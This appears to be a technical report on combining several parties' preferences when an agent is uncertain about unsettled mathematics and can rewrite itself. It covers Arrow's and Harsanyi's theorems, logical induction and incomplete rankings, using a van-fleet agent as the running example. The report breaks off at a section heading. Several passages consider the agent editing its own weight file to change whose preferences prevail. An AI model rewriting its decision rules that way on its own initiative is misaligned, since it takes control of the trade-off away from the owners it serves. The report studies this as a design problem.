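# Combining preferences when the agent is uncertain about mathematics and can rewrite itself

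## The problem and the theory it starts from

Preference aggregation is the task of turning the preferences of several parties into one ranking or one choice. Economists and philosophers have studied it since the eighteenth century, mostly for voters and societies. Their main theorems apply when the parties know every logical consequence of their beliefs and the decision procedure doesn't change. This report considers a harder problem, in which one agent acts for several sets of preferences, nobody has worked out some of the mathematics relevant to its choice, and the agent can rewrite its own decision procedure. No published theory covers all of this. The useful results come from social choice theory, Bayesian aggregation, work on uncertainty about mathematics and the study of self-modifying agents, and most of them solve an easier problem.

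Suppose Alice and Bob share a fleet of vans and set up a software agent to run it. Alice wants the vans to take medicine to forty rural clinics, Bob wants them to take children to school, and the vans can do only one of the two jobs. The value of the clinic job depends on whether some route reaches all forty clinics within a working day. The road distances already determine the answer, so there is nothing left to observe, but the calculation is long and nobody has done it. The clinic job is worth 10 to Alice if such a route exists and 4 if it doesn't, because the vans would then reach only some of the clinics. The school job is worth 6 to Bob either way, and neither owner gets anything from the other's job. The agent keeps a number for each owner in a file. It multiplies each owner's benefit from a job by that owner's number and picks the job with the higher total.

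With both numbers at 1, the agent should do the clinic job if the route exists (10 against 6) and the school job if it doesn't (6 against 4). If it has to act before calculating, and treats the two answers as equally likely, the clinic job is better on average (7 against 6). But the agent can also write to the file, and if it changes Bob's number to 2, the school job scores higher even when the route exists (12 against 10). Once the agent has calculated the answer, everyone can see who would gain from such an edit.

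Wei Dai posed a closely related problem in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Two people jointly build an AI without knowing facts such as how efficiently it will serve each of their goals. They can fix the weights on their utility functions now, but these will probably look wrong later. Or they can give the AI the two utility functions separately and let it set the weights by some formal bargaining solution when it knows more. Dai left open which they should do.

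A commenter on Dai's post suggested that a single person with conflicting values is in the same position as two people. Ordinarily such a person could settle the conflict by giving each self a weight and then acting on the averaged utilities, but ignorance of logical facts may be a reason to keep the selves separate for longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts that the mathematician Kenneth May put criteria in the place of voters in 1954. Experimenters had found that people who compare options in pairs often have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. May explained this by proposing that a person prefers whichever option is better on more criteria. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same problem in machines, whose parts can work against each other. In this report, "member" means any person, agent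 or part of an agent whose preferences go into the combination.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference ordering ranks alternatives from best to worst, with ties allowed. It is complete if the member can compare any two alternatives. It is transitive if a member who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. A utility function assigns numbers to the alternatives, with higher numbers for preferred ones. If the numbers represent only the ranking, averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. An even chance between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 from an even chance between 0 and 5. Replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now beats the first.

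To get numbers that one can sensibly average, Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought in lotteries. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Put Alice's worst outcome, no deliveries, at 0 and her best, all forty clinics, at 10. Then ask what chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, she would find exactly as good as partial service for certain. If her answer is 40 per cent, partial service goes at 4, which is where the 4 in the example comes from. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a member's preferences fit the ranking by expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

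- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the member finds at least one as good as the other.
- Transitivity: as above, now for lotteries.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a given chance of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, provided the remaining probability goes to the same thing in both cases.

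The resulting numbers are fixed except for the zero point and the unit. Multiplying them all by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves every preference unchanged.

People often violate the fourth axiom, independence. In an example of Maurice Allais's, many prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets out of 100 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many also prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets out of 100 pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400. The second choice is the first with the $2,400 prize removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 in the first to prefer the 34 tickets in the second. Decision theorists disagree about whether this pattern counts against people's choices or against the axiom. The disagreement matters here because Harsanyi's theorem, discussed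 below, uses the axiom.

### Rankings alone: Arrow's theorem

A profile is the list of all members' preferences, and an aggregation rule is a function from profiles to a joint preference or choice. Because a rule is a function, two different sets of instructions count as the same rule if they always turn the same inputs into the same outputs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

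Pairwise majority voting is the obvious candidate. Suppose a third owner, Carol, joins Alice and Bob and wants the vans for a food bank.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | clinics | schools | food bank |
| Bob | schools | food bank | clinics |
| Carol | food bank | clinics | schools |

Alice and Carol prefer clinics to schools. Alice and Bob prefer schools to the food bank. Bob and Carol prefer the food bank to clinics. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. An agent that follows majorities can therefore reach different results from the same rankings, depending on which options it compares first. If it compares clinics with schools and then compares the winner with the food bank, it chooses the food bank. If it starts with schools and the food bank, it chooses clinics.

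Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other rule does better, and laid down conditions that a rule should meet:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile of orderings.
- Social ordering: its result is always complete and transitive, so never a cycle.
- Pareto: if every member strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the joint ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the joint ranking of two alternatives depends only on how the members rank those two.
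- No dictator: there is no member whose strict preferences the joint ranking follows in every profile.

Arrow's theorem is that, with more than two alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. It doesn't apply to Alice and Bob with their two jobs, but it would if there were a third. Majority voting meets every condition except the second. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, fails the fourth. For example, with four alternatives, a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

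Unrestricted domain is a strong demand because the rule must handle every possible profile. Three alternatives can be ordered in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three members can present 2,197 profiles. Arrow made this demand because we choose the rule before learning what the members prefer. This reason is weaker when the members are parts of a single agent. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank given alternatives only one way, so a procedure for weighing moral criteria need not handle every profile.

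Arrow also allowed only rankings as inputs to the rule, since he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later allowed utilities as inputs and found that this alone does not remove the impossibility. The utilities must also be comparable between members, so that we can meaningfully say that Alice gains more than Bob loses.

### Weighted sums: Harsanyi's theorem

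John Harsanyi's 1955 result is more encouraging, partly because it puts no condition on how the joint ranking changes from one profile to another. Suppose that each member's preferences and the joint preferences satisfy the four axioms, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose also that the joint preferences meet a Pareto condition on lotteries: if one lottery is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good jointly, and if it is also better for some member, it is jointly better. Then the joint utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The common probabilities are essential, since *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that a fixed weighted sum can fail members whose beliefs differ.

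Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Each member's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and joint utility runs from 0 when both get their worst to 1 when both get their best. Let w be the joint utility when Alice gets her best and Bob his worst, and v the joint utility in the reverse case. Let x be the unknown joint utility of an outcome that Alice values at a and Bob at b.

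If Alice gets her part of this outcome while Bob gets his worst, the joint utility is wa. This is because Alice is indifferent between her part and a chance a of her best, and Bob is unaffected, so the Pareto condition requires the two options to have equal joint utility. By the same argument, Bob's part alone is worth vb. Next, compare two lotteries decided by a fair coin. In the first, heads gives both members their parts and tails gives both their worst, so the joint utility is x/2. In the second, heads gives Alice her part and Bob his worst, and tails does the reverse, so the joint utility is (wa + vb)/2. Each member has the same even chance of their part or their worst in both lotteries, and so is indifferent between them. By the Pareto condition, the lotteries must have equal joint utility, so x = wa + vb.

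The proof relies on outcomes that the vans cannot produce, such as both owners getting their best outcome. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this is harmless in ethics, where one may consider merely possible situations. They add that Harsanyi's original version holds without free recombination of outcomes, but the weights may then no longer be unique. That version also used a weaker Pareto condition, which covers only cases where all members are indifferent, and it permits zero or negative weights.

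The theorem does not supply the weights. With Alice's weight kept at 1, if Bob's is below two thirds, the clinic job wins whether or not the route exists. If Bob's is above five thirds, the school job always wins. The calculation affects what the agent should do only if Bob's weight is between those values, so whether the calculation is worth doing depends on a choice that the theorem leaves entirely open.

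It does not supply the scales either. Alice could state her utilities as 100 and 40 instead of 10 and 4. Her preferences would be the same, but with both weights at 1 the clinic job would now win in every case. A weight has meaning only relative to a scale, and preferences over lotteries cannot show that one unit of Alice's utility matches one unit of Bob's. Two people can rank every lottery the same way even if one finds the best outcome wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that a principle of impartiality, on which it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, would put everyone on one scale, but applying it requires comparing people's levels of well-being. Even then, as Sen objected, utility need not measure well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, the sum of utilities favours giving two people five units of well-being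 each over giving one person ten and the other none, although total well-being is the same.

A recent extension, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), gives each member and society a set of utility functions instead of just one. Under its Pareto condition, for any choice of one function from each member's set, society's set must contain a function that is essentially a weighted sum of those chosen. This suits a member who has not decided what she values, whereas Alice knows what she values but has not done the arithmetic.

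### What both theorems take for granted

Logical omniscience is the idealisation that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Standard probability theory assumes it. A statement can never be more probable than something it implies, and a true statement of arithmetic follows from any statement, so it must have probability 1 and a false one must have probability 0. The even odds on the route in the van example therefore broke the rules. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Seidenfeld quotes the passage in the slides *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019). Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic or calculation already settles but that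 nobody has worked out. Methods such as logical induction assign probabilities to these statements.

Harsanyi's theorem inherits the idealisation directly, because its proof applies the laws of probability at every step. Arrow's theorem contains no probabilities, but the idealisation enters through the profile of preferences. Suppose Alice ranks "the cheapest plan that reaches every clinic" above Bob's school plan and "plan 17" below it, and both descriptions turn out to refer to the same plan. The rule needs an ordering of plans, and Alice has only an ordering of descriptions. The rule is also idealised, because as a function it has a value for every profile, whether or not anyone could compute that value before the vans have to leave.

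Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes the procedure that will make its later decisions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, treat each action as a pair: something the agent does in the world, and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that always names its current policy never modifies itself, and if only one name is available, the model reduces to the standard one, in which actions affect only the environment. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) applies the same definition to agents that are less than perfectly rational. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because a learning algorithm is one fixed policy that responds to its history. Likewise, in the example of the vans, the agent is following its original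 rule if its program already contains the line "set Bob's number to 2 if the route exists". It replaces the rule only if it makes that change without such a line.

Neither theorem accounts for that difference. Arrow's rule ranks the alternatives but is not one of them, and Harsanyi's weights are constants in a single joint ranking. The theorems could be applied to a list of alternatives that includes "change Bob's number to 2", but how Alice and Bob rank that entry depends on what the altered agent would do next, and therefore on the calculation nobody has done. Demski and Garrabrant trace both idealisations to the same picture of the agent as a player outside a video game. The player may not know which game is running, but he knows what any given game does with any input and never has to think about changes to himself.

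Someone designing or judging the van agent faces these choices in roughly this order. She needs a way to write down the beliefs and preferences of members who have not done the arithmetic, and then has to work out which of Arrow's conditions still make sense for them. If Alice and Bob disagree about the facts, the weights have to take account of that, and she needs a rule for whether the weights change once the calculation is finished. The loser may then appeal to a deal that both would have signed before knowing the result, and the agent must honour it or refuse. She also has to choose between a single merged utility function and a lasting procedure that keeps the members' preferences separate. She can then test the design by asking whether a voting rule is self-selective, meaning that members who used it to choose among rules would pick that same rule, and whether the agent, with write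 access to its own file, would leave the file unchanged.

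## Describing beliefs and preferences when their consequences are unknown

Before the van agent can combine Alice's and Bob's preferences, someone has to write down their probabilities and utilities. Both are hard to specify when a member hasn't done the arithmetic.

Suppose Alice gives probability 0.7 to the statement that three vans are enough to serve all forty clinics, and 0.4 to the statement that a certain long system of equations has a solution in whole numbers. An engineer wrote the equations so that they have a solution exactly when three vans are enough, but Alice hasn't seen the proof.

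These numbers break the laws of probability. If two statements can't both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities, so that sum can't exceed 1. "Three vans are enough" and "the equations have no solution" can't both be true. Alice gives the first a probability of 0.7, and she gives a solution 0.4, which implies 0.6 for the second, so the sum is 1.3. The same law explains why a statement can't be more probable than something it implies. If A implies B, then A and not-B can't both be true, so P(A) + 1 − P(B) is at most 1. If B also implies A, the two probabilities must be equal. This derivation doesn't depend on what Alice knows, so her numbers break the law whether or not anyone has proved the equivalence.

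No program can obey these laws for every statement of arithmetic. If one could, we could use it to build a complete, consistent and computable extension of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. Even though we know how to calculate the digits of pi, no computer could run long enough to reach the 10^100th.

### The bookmaker who has the proof

The traditional argument for the laws, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Alice thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if three vans are enough, and 40 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the equations have a solution. A bookmaker sells her the first ticket and buys the second, so he starts 30 cents ahead.

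| Case | Bookmaker pays Alice | Alice pays bookmaker | His result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vans enough, equations solvable | $1 | $1 | +$0.30 |
| Vans not enough, equations not solvable | nothing | nothing | +$0.30 |
| Vans enough, equations not solvable | $1 | nothing | −$0.70 |
| Vans not enough, equations solvable | nothing | $1 | +$1.30 |

A bookmaker who has the proof knows that the last two cases are impossible, so he makes a sure 30 cents. A bookmaker without it could place the same bets, and would in fact win, but as far as he knows he might lose 70 cents.

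This makes the Dutch book a weak argument against Alice. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) recounts Ellery Eells's 1990 observation that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the other party lacks to make such a book. Similarly, someone who has seen a coin land heads can take money for certain from a person who still assigns heads a probability of 0.5, and nobody concludes that this person reasons badly. Alice's loss shows that she lacks information. To show that she reasons badly, the bookmaker would have to beat her without knowing more than she does, or at least without being able to calculate more.

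### Relaxing the laws

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the laws of probability should apply to what is possible as far as the agent knows. On this view, a person may know A, and know that A implies B, without having inferred B. Until she does, she need not be as sure of B as of A. Alice may keep her probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 until she learns of the equivalence, and then she must make them equal. In 2004, Haim Gaifman limited deduction in a different way. His agent assigns probabilities within a limited set of sentences, and only the implications it can prove within that set constrain those probabilities.

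These proposals allow Alice's beliefs, but they also allow unreasonable ones. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the law until someone proves the implication leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. Alice could give probability 0.99 to the 10^100th digit of pi being a 9 and divide the remaining 0.01 among the other nine digits. Her probabilities would add up to 1 and conflict with nothing she can prove. But she has no reason to favour 9, and a sensible person would give each digit about 0.1.

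Economists approached the problem through choice. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, starts from the preferences of an agent who doesn't know all the implications of what she knows. He derives from them a set of subjective states of the world, some of which may be logically impossible, together with probabilities and utilities such that she acts as if she maximised expected utility over those states. In a companion paper, *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents*, he infers the agent's logic from her preferences, just as one infers her utility function. *Impossible states at work* compares the popular solutions from the logic of knowledge and likewise favours non-standard states as the basis for extending the theory to probability and choice.

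Alice's impossible states are the last two rows of the table. She might assign probability 0.3 to both statements being true, 0.2 to neither, 0.4 to the vans being enough without a solution, and 0.1 to a solution without the vans being enough. These add up to 1 and give her 0.7 for the vans being enough and 0.4 for a solution. They also make the bookmaker's average gain zero, which is why she finds his bets fair. If she then sees the proof and applies Bayes's rule, she drops the two impossible states and rescales the others, so the probability of each statement becomes 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

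The answer depends on how she spread her belief over the four states. If she had given 0.1 to both statements, 0.6 to the vans alone, 0.3 to the equations alone and nothing to neither, she would have started from the same 0.7 and 0.4, but the proof would have made her certain that three vans are enough. So asking members for a probability for each statement isn't enough. One also has to know how likely they think each combination of statements is, and forty statements have more than a trillion combinations. Lipman's representation exists under very weak conditions, so it is a good way to describe Alice, but it rules out so little that an agent who gives 0.99 to the digit 9 fits it too.

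### Logical induction

Another approach keeps the bookmaker but limits his computing power. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproved statements and considers arbitrage by traders with limited computational resources. Logical induction, developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, is the most developed theory of this kind.

The reasoner publishes a price for every statement each day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.

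A trader is a program that places buy and sell orders each day based on the prices up to and including that day's. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. One simple trader compares the prices of a statement and its double negation. If they differ by 30 cents, it buys 0.3 shares of the cheaper one and sells 0.3 shares of the more expensive one, earning 9 cents whether or not the statement is true.

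The size of each order has to vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could exploit a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. The trader would buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, so the reasoner would lose money at every price. If a trader's orders vary continuously and it buys at low prices and sells at high ones, it must do nothing at some price in between, and the reasoner can post that price.

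Because theorems are published gradually, the theory also needs a way to value shares in open questions. Each day, it uses every assignment of "true" and "false" that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Each assignment gives a value to the trader's cash and shares. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. For example, suppose the reasoner prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit.

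A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Alice's loss of 30 cents doesn't violate this criterion. She would violate it only if some efficient trader could keep collecting gains from her, with no limit on the total, while never risking more than a fixed sum.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm has to withstand infinitely many traders at once, and each day it works as follows:

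1. It puts the traders on budgets. For each trader and each whole number of dollars b, it makes a copy that can't lose more than b. It shrinks any order that could take the copy past that limit under some assignment that is still open, and it stops the copy if the original trader has already lost that much. A trader that exploits the market has a floor under its losses, so a large enough budget leaves it unaffected.
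2. It pools the orders. It works through a list of all efficiently computable traders, admitting one more each day, and adds up the orders of all the copies. It multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), which keeps the pool's worst possible loss to $2. If any single trader exploits the market, the pool does too.
3. It sets prices against the pool. Imagine raising the price of everything the pool would buy and lowering the price of everything it would sell, within the limits of zero and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays put under this adjustment. At those prices the pool either leaves a statement alone, buys it for $1 or sells it for nothing, so it can't profit however the truth turns out. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the pool gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n.

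The pool's total gains over all time are less than $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does. The algorithm can set prices without information about which statements are true, because the prices limit its losses under every assignment of truth values.

### What the prices guarantee, and when

Each price converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so the price of a theorem approaches $1 and equivalent statements end up at the same price.

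A logical inductor can price theorems accurately before their proofs appear. This makes it better than much cruder methods that also get the theorems right in the end, such as pricing everything at zero and raising each theorem to $1 when its proof appears. If a program can quickly write out an endless series of theorems, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Similarly, if the engineer's method produces an endless series of paired statements like Alice's, the price gap within the nth pair on day n shrinks towards zero, even if the proof for that pair is still far off.

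When there is no usable pattern, the prices approach frequencies. One example is the digits of pi at positions that grow too fast for anyone to calculate the digits in time. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as the series goes on. The price for a particular digit stays near there until that digit is calculated, then moves to zero or $1. The prices therefore can't keep assigning a probability of 0.99 to the digit 9, which Hacking's proposal allowed.

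Garrabrant and colleagues point out that some reasonable demands cannot be met together. No computable method can both reach coherent probabilities in the limit and, as it confirms more and more cases, approach certainty that every whole number has a given property.

All these guarantees concern the long run, which is a more serious weakness for anyone with a deadline. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices on any finite number of days are replaced with arbitrary prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. A trader may profit from the mistake, but only by a limited amount, and the criterion rules out only unlimited gains.

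We also can't compute how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to $1. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then test whether any statement is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a day when the price is outside a margin the program said it would stay within. The first search would succeed if the statement is provable, and the second would succeed if it isn't, because an unprovable statement's price settles below $1. But no program can decide in general which statements of arithmetic are provable, so no program can compute these days.

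The owners want to know by Monday morning whether one route exists, but the criterion allows any probability for that statement on Monday. Alice and Bob could each use a logical inductor and put the chance at 5 and 95 per cent respectively without violating the criterion. They would agree once the calculation was finished, but by then the agreement would be of little use. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that it doesn't decide what to think about, whereas the van agent should spend its time on the route and not on distant digits of pi. A member's early probabilities therefore shouldn't be treated as authoritative just because they come from a logical inductor. The unreliability of early probabilities is also a problem for updateless agents, which keep to the policy that looked best from their starting beliefs.

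### Preferences that change with the arithmetic

Preferences have the same problems. In an earlier example, Alice ranked "the cheapest plan that reaches every clinic" above Bob's school plan and "plan 17" below it, without knowing that the two descriptions fit the same plan. Someone who knows this can also take money from her. If she holds plan 17, she will pay a dollar to swap it for the school plan, and another dollar to swap that for a voucher for the cheapest plan that reaches every clinic. When she redeems the voucher, she gets plan 17 back and is two dollars poorer. The trick works only once, because she learns that the descriptions match when she redeems the voucher.

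Recording Alice's preferences by description keeps her ranking consistent, but the joint ranking may then put the same plan in two places under different descriptions. Recording her preferences by plan avoids this only if somebody first works out which descriptions refer to the same plan.

Even when there is only one description, Alice may not have finished calculating her utilities. The clinic job is worth either 10 or 4 to her, depending on the route, but nobody has worked out which. Logical induction estimates such a value by assigning probabilities to statements of the form "the value is greater than x" and averaging them over evenly spaced thresholds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the job is worth either 1 or 0.4. With thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the value certainly exceeds the first two and, at even odds on the route, exceeds each of the other three with probability 0.5. The average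 is 3.5/5 = 0.7, which matches the 7 out of 10 from ordinary expected utility.

Garrabrant and colleagues average over thresholds, which always gives an answer between 0 and 1. The more obvious method is to split the scale into intervals and multiply each by the probability that the value lies in it. They avoid this because an inductor's probabilities may not yet reflect the fact that the quantity has only one value. The probabilities could then be high for several intervals at once, giving an average above the top of the scale.

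Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these estimates add up in the long run, which matters for an agent that adds up utilities. If one quantity is provably a weighted sum of two others, then over an efficiently generated series of such cases, the estimate of the sum approaches the weighted sum of the estimates. On any particular day, the two may differ. With both weights at 1, the van agent might value a mixed timetable at 5 for Alice and 3 for Bob, but at 9 rather than 8 for the two together. An agent that estimates the joint score directly could then choose differently from one that estimates each owner's benefit and adds them, although the two methods are equivalent under Harsanyi's formula.

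Some changes in a member's preferences aren't refinements of an estimate. Demski and Garrabrant discuss ontological crises, in which an agent discovers that it stated its goal in terms that don't fit the real world. Suppose Alice's utility counts the clinics a van reaches, but the agent's improved model of the district contains mobile nurses and shared buildings and nothing that clearly corresponds to a clinic. The agent can't work out what she wants by doing more arithmetic. She, or someone acting for her, has to restate her preferences.

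The profile is an estimate that can change as the agent calculates more. With both weights at 1, the school job scores 6 and the clinic job scores 4 + 6p, where p is the current probability that the route exists. The agent should switch to the schools if p falls below one third. If a partial calculation lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2, the clinic job's score falls from 7 to 5.2 and the agent chooses the school job instead, although neither owner has changed their mind about what matters.

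A member can trust the agent's later estimate and still prefer that the agent not compute it. Logical inductors have a form of trust in their own later opinions. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a statement more than 95 per cent, a logical inductor already gives the statement about 95 per cent or more, even if it now considers the statement unlikely. But suppose the agent now gives even odds that the route exists. If it acts at once, it chooses the clinics, and Alice expects 7 and Bob nothing. If it finishes the calculation first, it chooses the clinics only when the route exists, so Alice expects 5 and Bob 3. Finishing the calculation raises the total from 7 to 8 but leaves Alice worse off.

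## Checking which axioms of social choice still apply

Alice can vote before anyone has done the arithmetic, either by reporting her best guess about every pair of plans or by leaving out the pairs she can't yet compare. If she guesses, and her guesses don't form a cycle, her ranking is complete and Arrow's theorem applies in full, because the theorem puts no condition on where a ranking comes from or how long it will last. If she leaves pairs out, her ranking is incomplete and the theorem no longer applies as it stands.

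### Rankings with gaps

*Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) treats a ranking as a set of statements of the form "x is at least as good as y". The set must be transitive but may omit some pairs, for instance because the member lacks information or computing power. The paper keeps independence but replaces the Pareto condition with two requirements. The joint ranking must include every statement that all members accept and exclude every statement that no member accepts.

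The Pareto rule meets these conditions without a dictator. It puts a statement in the joint ranking only if every member accepts it, so it can leave the order of some options undecided. In the earlier profile where the majorities formed a cycle, Alice, Bob and Carol don't all agree on the order of any two jobs, so the joint ranking is blank.

Endriss and Grandi prove that, with three or more options, every rule that meets the conditions is an oligarchy, meaning that the joint ranking contains a statement exactly when everyone in a fixed group accepts it. The Pareto rule is the oligarchy of all members, and a dictatorship is an oligarchy of one.

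Their proof uses winning coalitions, the groups whose acceptance is enough to put a statement in the joint ranking. Independence means that, for each pair of options, only which members accept the statement matters. Transitivity then implies that the same coalitions win for every pair. For example, suppose everyone accepts that schools are at least as good as the food bank. If a coalition can get "clinics at least as good as schools" into the joint ranking, then "clinics at least as good as the food bank" must also be in it, even if only that coalition accepts it.

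Suppose that Alice and Bob form a winning coalition, and so do Bob and Carol. Alice and Bob accept that clinics are at least as good as schools, Bob and Carol accept that schools are at least as good as the food bank, and only Bob accepts that clinics are at least as good as the food bank. The joint ranking must contain the first two statements, so by transitivity it must contain the third, which makes Bob a winning coalition by himself. In general, the members common to two winning coalitions also form a winning coalition. In a finite group, repeating this step leads to a smallest winning coalition, which is the oligarchy.

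A van agent has to act, so a blank ranking is little help. *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, by Pini, Rossi and colleagues, considers rankings that may leave some pairs of options uncompared but must have an option at least as good as every other or an option at least as bad as every other. Endriss and Grandi show that a rule that always produces such a ranking from members' rankings of the same kind must be a dictatorship. This follows from the result on oligarchies. If Alice and Bob both belonged to the oligarchy and ranked the jobs in opposite orders, they would agree on no comparison. The joint ranking would be blank, with neither a best option nor a worst one, so the oligarchy can have only one member.

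This particular class isn't necessary. Endriss and Grandi point out that it would be enough to require the joint ranking to contain at least one comparison whenever each member's ranking does.

Pini and colleagues' own theorem differs in that it allows members any gaps in their rankings, restricts only the joint ranking, and applies unanimity only to strict preferences. They conclude that there is a weak dictator, a member whose strict preferences the joint ranking never reverses, although it may leave some of those pairs unranked. Under the Pareto rule every member is a weak dictator, but here exactly one is, because two weak dictators with opposite rankings would again leave the joint ranking blank, which the restriction forbids.

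In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) give up transitivity instead and let the agent choose lotteries over the options. They identify which preferences over lotteries allow rules that treat all members alike and satisfy both Pareto and independence. A best lottery always exists, even when the joint preferences are circular. For the cycle of three jobs, it gives each job an equal chance. But the restriction on preferences is severe, because a member's ranking of the jobs must completely determine their ranking of the lotteries.

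### Gaps that a calculation will fill

Pini and colleagues treat a gap in a ranking as real incomparability, as between an apartment and a house, and leave gaps due to ignorance to future work. The difference matters for Alice because her gaps have correct answers that she hasn't computed yet. Suppose she puts clinics and schools above the food bank but can't yet compare the two. Bob still ranks schools first, then the food bank, then clinics. Carol ranks the food bank first, then clinics, then schools. If the calculation leads Alice to prefer schools, then schools beat both other jobs by a majority. If it leads her to prefer clinics, the cycle returns. A necessary majority winner would win however Alice filled the gap, so schools are only a possible one.

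Pini and colleagues adapt majority voting to such profiles. Their rule ranks x above y only if the members who prefer x outnumber those who prefer y and those who haven't compared the two combined. In the example, schools rank above the food bank and the food bank above clinics, but schools and clinics remain unranked, so the result isn't transitive. They prove that the rule gives a transitive result, with no weak dictator, if every way of filling the gaps meets a condition due to Sen: among any three options, there is one that no member ranks first, or that no member ranks second, or that no member ranks last. The example fails this condition because one way of filling Alice's gap produces the cycle.

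This version of majority voting suits unfinished calculations. Once more than half of all members support x, filling in missing comparisons can't reverse the result, so the agent can act on it before the calculations are finished. This isn't guaranteed if members report best guesses, because they may later revise them.

### What the other conditions mean for provisional rankings

Unrestricted domain becomes more demanding when a rule takes beliefs as well as preferences. Kruger (2014), in *Actions in Social Choice*, counts the possible inputs to such a rule. With three possible states of the world, a member can regard any of seven non-empty sets of states as possible. For three members, this multiplies the earlier 2,197 profiles by 7 × 7 × 7, to 753,571. If the states are answers to a calculation, many of these profiles include a member who regards an impossible answer as possible, and nobody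 can exclude those profiles without finishing the calculation.

The Pareto condition can commit the agent to a preference that nobody will keep. All three owners might prefer a clinic timetable because they all think that a certain route exists, and all might drop it when they learn that it doesn't. A safer version requires agreement in every case that is still open: if each member would prefer the timetable whatever the calculation shows, the agent should prefer it too. (Members can also agree on a plan because they hold conflicting beliefs, which is a separate problem.)

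Independence can force the agent to ignore evidence. Suppose Carol has studied the road distances and ranks "the forty-clinic timetable" above her own food bank, though she would never rank partial service above it. Her ranking is evidence that the route exists, which matters to the choice between clinics and schools. But a rule that satisfies independence can't use her ranking of the food bank to compare those two.

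### Settling the facts before or after the vote

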